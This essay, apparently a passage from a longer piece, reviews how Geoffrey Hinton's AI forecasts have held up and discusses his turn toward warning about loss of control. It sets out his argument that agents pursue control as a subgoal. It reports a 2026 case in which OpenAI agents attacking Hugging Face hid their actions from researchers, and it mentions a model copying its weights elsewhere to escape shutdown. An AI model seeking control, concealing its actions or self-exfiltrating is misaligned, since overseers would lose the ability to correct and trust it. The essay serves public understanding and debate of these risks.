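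Other researchers have got very different results. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) describes an experiment by Temtsin and colleagues with no time limit, in which people identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine 97% of the time. The difference may be due to the lack of a time limit or to GPT-4 Turbo's being an older model.

Rahimov and colleagues also ran their own test, in which a model that could pass a simple version failed a stricter one. In the simple version, people chatted with a single partner for two minutes. In the stricter one, they compared a person with a machine for five minutes, took a quiz to check that they understood the task, and earned a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer. The person they chatted with was also trying to help them. Because so much changed at once, it's hard to know which change made the model fail.

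Speech seems to be harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly 73% of the time overall, and 84% of the time when a machine was taking part.

Hinton's forecast for a two-hour test can't be judged yet, because Jones and Bergen left tests of an hour or more to future work. The main period he gave also doesn't begin until 2028. But he thought success before the end of the 2020s was very unlikely, and that already looks too cautious, because models can pass for people in 15-minute text conversations.

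### Too slow on translation, too fast on medicine

By 2019 Hinton knew that he could underestimate his own methods. At I/O he said he had thought it would be a very long time before networks could translate between languages. The network turns the words into big vectors, lets these interact and converts the result back into words. Traditional AI assumed that the work was done on strings of symbols, which seems plausible because translation starts and ends with them. In 2012 Hinton wouldn't have believed that the vector approach would work for many languages within five years.

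He made the opposite mistake with medical images. In 2016 he predicted that networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten, and he said that people should stop training radiologists. In May 2024 he told Thompson that he had been wrong and that it would take another five to ten years, which means 2029 to 2034. He thought AI at that time was comparable with quite good experts on many kinds of images, but not all.

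Hinton partly blamed medicine for being slow to adopt new things. That explains why hospitals didn't buy the software, but it is a weak explanation for a mistaken forecast of how well it would work. His other explanation, that he had overestimated short-term progress, is more convincing.

He had used the same example with Ford in 2018, when he said that progress would be uneven. He expected networks to be much better than people at interpreting medical images but still much worse at reasoning about them. He was right that progress would be uneven, and this is probably the best of his general forecasts, but he seems to have been wrong about which of the two tasks would be easier for networks.

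Hinton's errors may follow a pattern. His predictions were too slow for translation and mathematical reasoning, which look like work with symbols, and too fast for medical images, which look like perception. This would make sense for someone who had spent his career arguing against symbolic AI and had his greatest success with photographs. Three cases aren't much evidence, though, and other experts made similar mistakes without his history. In October 2014, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that machines would need at least 20 more years of basic research before they could describe the content of an image. A month later, the New Yorker reported, Google announced a network that wrote captions for pictures.

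### An AI winter and a shortage of reviewers

Hinton also predicted in the December 2018 interview that there would be no "AI winter", a period when disappointment leads investors and governments to cut funding, as happened in earlier decades. So far he has been right. A few months before, he had told Ford that AI couldn't all be hype because it already recognised the speech on your phone and the objects in your photographs. This was a fair reply to people who thought deep learning was a dead end, but it doesn't rule out a crash, since the web was already useful in 2000 and investors in internet companies still lost large sums.

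Hinton also predicted that the shortage of experienced reviewers for research papers would correct itself within a few years. But the number of papers kept growing. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, received about 4,900 submissions in 2018 and more than 21,000 in 2025.

Reviewing depends on how many experienced people there are for each new paper. A crude estimate compares a year's submissions with those from five years earlier, when that year's experienced reviewers were starting out. NeurIPS had about 1,400 submissions in 2013, or 29% of the 2018 total, and about 9,500 in 2020, or 44% of the 2025 total. The imbalance may therefore have eased a little as growth slowed, but seven years after Hinton's forecast it was still far from correcting itself.

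## Why Hinton changed his mind in 2023

In both Wired interviews, Hinton assumed that AI would improve by becoming more like the brain. He had believed this for most of his life but stopped in early 2023. He decided that digital computers can learn in a way that brains can't, and he began to expect machines to overtake people within a couple of decades at most.

The belief went back to his schooldays, when a friend suggested that the brain might spread each memory over many cells, as a hologram spreads a picture. In an interview that Technology Times republished, Hinton said he had spent 50 years trying to make computer models that learn a bit like the brain. He told Ford in 2018 that the brain might not use backpropagation. If it didn't, he thought whatever it used instead would be worth trying in machines.

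### Trillion-weight chips and capsules

In the December 2018 interview, Hinton said artificial networks were at least 10,000 times smaller than the brain, which has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. That would give the networks 10 billion weights at most. He took the gap as a clue that brains learn differently. A person who lives to 70 gets about 2.2 billion seconds of experience, so the brain has roughly 45,000 synapses for each second of its life. It can use many connections to learn quickly from a few examples.

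Hinton thought hardware was part of the problem. Most computers keep a network's weights in separate memory, and fetching them takes so much energy that programmers reuse each one many times. He showed Wired a chip from the British company Graphcore that stores weights on the processor. He hoped such chips would lead to networks with a trillion weights that used only a billion on each example.

Developers have since built networks of that size, mostly on ordinary AI chips. In a design called mixture of experts, a small part of the network selects a few blocks of weights for each fragment of text, and the rest stay idle. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights and uses 32 billion at a time. That is about 3%, compared with the 0.1% Hinton had in mind. Hinton helped develop this design, co-authoring papers on it in 1991 and 2017.

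But these networks lack the brain's main attraction, which was its ability to learn from little data. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion fragments of text, while someone who took in 20,000 words a day for 70 years would take in about 500 million words. Developers use the design because it saves computation.

Capsules, Hinton's own brain-inspired project, fared similarly. At I/O he explained one of the ideas behind them with a puzzle, according to VoiceTube's transcript. The puzzle is to slice a tetrahedron, a solid with four identical triangular faces, so that the cut is a square. Most people can't see how. The square is easier to find if they picture the same solid as two pens, one above the other at right angles, with every point on the first joined to every point on the second. A slice near the top is a long rectangle running one way, and a slice near the bottom is a long rectangle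 running the other way, so a slice somewhere in between must be a square.

Hinton concluded that people see an object within a frame of reference, and that the choice of frame matters. A capsule network would represent the frame of a whole object and multiply it by the known relation between the whole and each part to get the part's frame. The network could then recognize the object from a new viewpoint without relearning it.

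The other idea was to let the network decide where to send information, and by May 2019 Hinton said transformers did this. A transformer scores each word in a passage against the others and draws most heavily on those with the highest scores. Researchers at Google invented it to improve machine translation, not to model the brain. This could have made Hinton doubt that the brain was the best guide, but it doesn't seem to have done so in 2019.

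### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton explained his change of mind to Thompson in May 2024. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he had been trying to work out how analogue computers could run large language models on 30 watts, roughly what a brain uses, instead of megawatts. Analogue chips save energy by using the physics of the circuit to do arithmetic. But no two chips are exactly alike, so weights learned on one won't work properly on another. While working on this, Hinton became convinced that the ability to copy weights exactly was worth more than the extra energy digital computers need.

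Suppose a developer makes k identical copies of a network and gives each one a different part of the data. Each copy uses backpropagation to compute its gradient, the list of slopes showing how every weight affects the error. Call these lists g₁, g₂, … gₖ. The developer averages them and changes the weights of every copy in the same way:

w ← w − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ)/k

The copies are still identical afterwards, and each has learned from data that only the others saw. If 1,000 copies each read a different thousandth of the internet, they all end up with weights shaped by all of it.

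People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. A change to a synapse that helps one person is no use to another, whose brain has no matching synapse. Instead, Hinton said, one person produces a sentence and the listener tries to work out how to change their own brain so that they might have said it.

He called this slow and inefficient, and a rough calculation shows why. English carries about one bit per letter, so a 100-letter sentence carries about 100 bits. A network with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, can share 16 trillion bits at every step. That overstates the advantage, since engineers have found that they can often leave out more than 99% of a gradient and still train a network about as well, but leaving out 99% would still leave 160 billion bits.

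The copies pool what they learn only during training, though. When a chatbot helps you with your taxes, the other copies learn nothing from it unless the developer later trains on the conversation.

All of this was known before 2023. Google had been training networks on many machines at once for about a decade, and Hinton had given Ford both halves of the argument in the 2018 interview that Packt published. He said that very advanced AI would need communities of systems, because a community can see much more data than one system. He also said that people can't give each other their connection strengths, which would be useless in a different brain. But he didn't combine these points. When Ford asked about communities of AI systems, Hinton said they would be like people, who learn most of what they know from what others have already worked out. He didn't mention that machines could share their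 connection strengths instead of teaching each other.

### The same numbers, read the other way

Hinton also changed his mind about what the size comparison implied. In May 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that large language models had at most a trillion connections, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He thought backpropagation might therefore be a better learning method than the brain's. He similarly told Scott Pelley of CBS, in an exchange reproduced by Digital Scholarship, that chatbots seem to have "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

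In 2018 Hinton was impressed by how much a brain learns from each example, and in 2023 by how much a network stores in each connection. These views are compatible, because a network can learn less than a brain from each example and still store more in each connection. But he also told MIT Technology Review that once a language model has been through its long training, it can pick up a new task from a few examples about as fast as a person can.

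The comparison is still rough, because a synapse isn't equivalent to a weight and much of the brain handles seeing, moving and keeping the body alive, which a test of general knowledge doesn't measure. The copying argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on counting connections.

Hinton expected the gap in size to close as well. He described digital intelligence as "just not scaled up quite as big" as the brain, and TIME estimated in 2023 that AI systems could reach 100 trillion connections in less than five years. Leading companies now rarely publish the sizes of their models, so it's hard to say how close the models are to that number.

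### How far his dates moved

In March 2023 Hinton told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI in "20 to 50 years", and that he now thought it might take 20 years or less. On 1 May The New York Times quoted him as saying he had thought machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Two days later he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, though without much confidence.

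Hinton's recollection fits the record fairly well, but it makes his earlier view sound more definite than it was. His 10-to-100-year answer to Ford covered both of the ranges he remembered and decades on either side. His new range also starts in 2028, but it ends in 2043 instead of 2118. The comparison is only approximate because his answer to Ford was about conversation. Still, Hinton seems to have changed his mind mainly by ruling out the distant dates and taking the near ones seriously.

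Hinton revised his forecast again in late 2025. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he predicted that superintelligent AI would arrive "even sooner than I expected" because so much money and talent was going into it. He predicted this even though GPT-5 had disappointed him. When he asked it whether Geoffrey Hinton had won a Nobel Prize, it answered that Hinton had not, and that he must be thinking of the Turing Award.

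### From misuse to loss of control

Before 2023, most of the dangers Hinton talked about came from people. He told Ford that he worried about election manipulation and weapons that kill without a person making the decision. He thought governments should treat such weapons like chemical ones. He also thought the outcome of automation depended on whether society shared the gains, and he supported a basic income. He considered two threats to human existence "much bigger than AI": nuclear war, and a disgruntled graduate student making a virus that was contagious, lethal and slow to show symptoms. He said people should worry about those and not about ultra-intelligent systems.

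Hinton had long been relaxed about the idea of hostile machines. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, it didn't bother him that the world-destroying AI was a neural network. According to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023), he was pleased that the film made the technology look promising.

In March 2023, CBS asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and he answered, "It's not inconceivable" (Smithsonian Magazine, *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*). By May, he was calling AI a fairly imminent "existential threat" at a conference covered by MIT Sloan. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he hadn't slept properly for months.

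Hinton left Google that spring. He told both Thompson and Zhao that he had planned to retire at 75 anyway. He timed his departure so that he could speak freely to The New York Times. Fortune (2023) oversimplified this when it reported that he resigned specifically to share his concerns.

The copying argument explains why machines might become smarter than people, and in 2024 Hinton gave Thompson another argument for why that would be dangerous. If you ask an AI agent to get you from Europe to North America, it needs a subgoal, such as getting you to the airport. An agent that can choose its own subgoals will find that getting more control helps with almost any task. Eventually it might work out that it could give people what they want without letting them control anything. If such a system ever became slightly more interested in itself than in people, Hinton said, "we'd be done for".

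Long before 2023, Hinton doubted that people could control a machine smarter than they are. When the New Yorker's reporter asked him about it in 2015, he said it was like asking whether a child can control his parents. He added that a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring. A decade later he used this exception in a proposal, telling Zhao that developers should build AI that cares about people as a mother cares about her baby. So he changed his mind more about how soon the problem of control would arrive than about whether it existed.

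### His warnings in 2026

On 16 September 2026 Hinton addressed a closed briefing for US senators, and afterwards he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). The following week he gave an example of a subgoal going wrong. He said a moderately intelligent AI that had to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. He thought more intelligence could make people safer if the AI's main concern was their well-being, but said its main concern at present was the goal it had been given.

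He wanted governments to have independent evaluators test new models, much as regulators test drugs. He had made a similar argument to Wired in 2018, saying that systems should be judged by their performance instead of their explanations.

In October Hinton told the Guardian that people were creating "alien beings" and had only a couple of years to adapt. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that he has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. On 3 November he said it might turn out that people would have been better off never developing AI. He also warned, according to Booth (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, that AI could cause a large incident in 2026 or 2027, perhaps by temporarily knocking out the power grid or the financial system. Later that month he told Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence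 warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind. He thought AI was close to being able to develop its own successors without human help.

### Does copying make AI dangerous?

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, rejects both parts of the argument. Hinton told Thompson that they differed mainly over how intelligent the systems already were: "Yann thinks a cat's more intelligent." LeCun also disputes that networks have seen more of the world than people have. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old's eyes had taken in about 50 times as much data as the biggest language models had trained on.

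That is a fair reason not to compare people and machines by counting words. But most of what the eye takes in repeats what it saw a moment earlier, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason. The mathematics AI has produced in 2026 also makes it hard to rank these systems below a cat overall, although a cat is still better than most robots at crossing a cluttered room.

LeCun's other objection is harder to answer. He told the BBC in 2023 that the fear of AI taking over was "a projection of human nature on machines". A system could know everything on the internet without wanting to run anything. Hinton's subgoal argument is meant to answer this, because a machine could seek control as a means to another goal without wanting control for its own sake. The argument shows that control would be useful to an agent, but not that a trained agent would seize it against its developer's wishes.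 Hinton accepted part of this point when Thompson imagined an AI tying him up to get him to the airport on time. He replied that a very intelligent system should be able to avoid such obvious mistakes.

There is now some evidence from real systems for Hinton's claim that agents can adopt harmful subgoals that nobody gave them. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hinton pointed out that the agents worked out how to collaborate and hid what they were doing from the researchers. But they had been told to find a way to exploit a software flaw, which already involves some hacking, so the case is weaker evidence about agents with harmless jobs.

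Exact copying also helps with safety, since a developer can switch off every copy of a model but one and study that one. This fails if someone steals the weights or the model manages to copy them elsewhere, because switching off the original doesn't stop the other copies.

### How much weight do his forecasts deserve?

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein that "all of [Hinton's] predictions have been wrong" and that the 10% to 20% figure was "not grounded on science". He also called predictions of AI doom "hurtful", according to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026).

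The first complaint is false. Hinton was right that neural networks would take over speech and vision, and he has been right so far that there would be no AI winter. Huang has a better case about the percentage. No calculation leads from shared gradients to a 10% chance of extinction, and Hinton said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50%. He gave the lower range to account for people who disagreed with him.

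Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison leaves out what people would lose by staying off, and Hinton himself expects AI to bring large benefits in medicine. But most people would refuse the bus at 1% too. To dismiss the warning, Huang would have to show that the risk is tiny, not just that nobody can measure it.

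Kennedy asks why you wouldn't listen to a man who has devoted his life to understanding how AI works. One reason for caution is that Hinton's expertise is in how networks learn, which doesn't equip him to predict how governments will react or how well safety research will go. Another is that the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award disagree. Hinton told Thompson that he and Bengio had very similar views about the dangers, while LeCun, with much the same expertise, thinks the fear is misplaced. Hinton also doesn't claim to be indispensable, and told Zhao that without him AI might have arrived a week or two later.

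His warning of a large incident is easier to check than his percentages. If AI has not caused a blackout or anything else on that scale by the end of 2027, he will have been wrong about the timing, as he was about radiologists.
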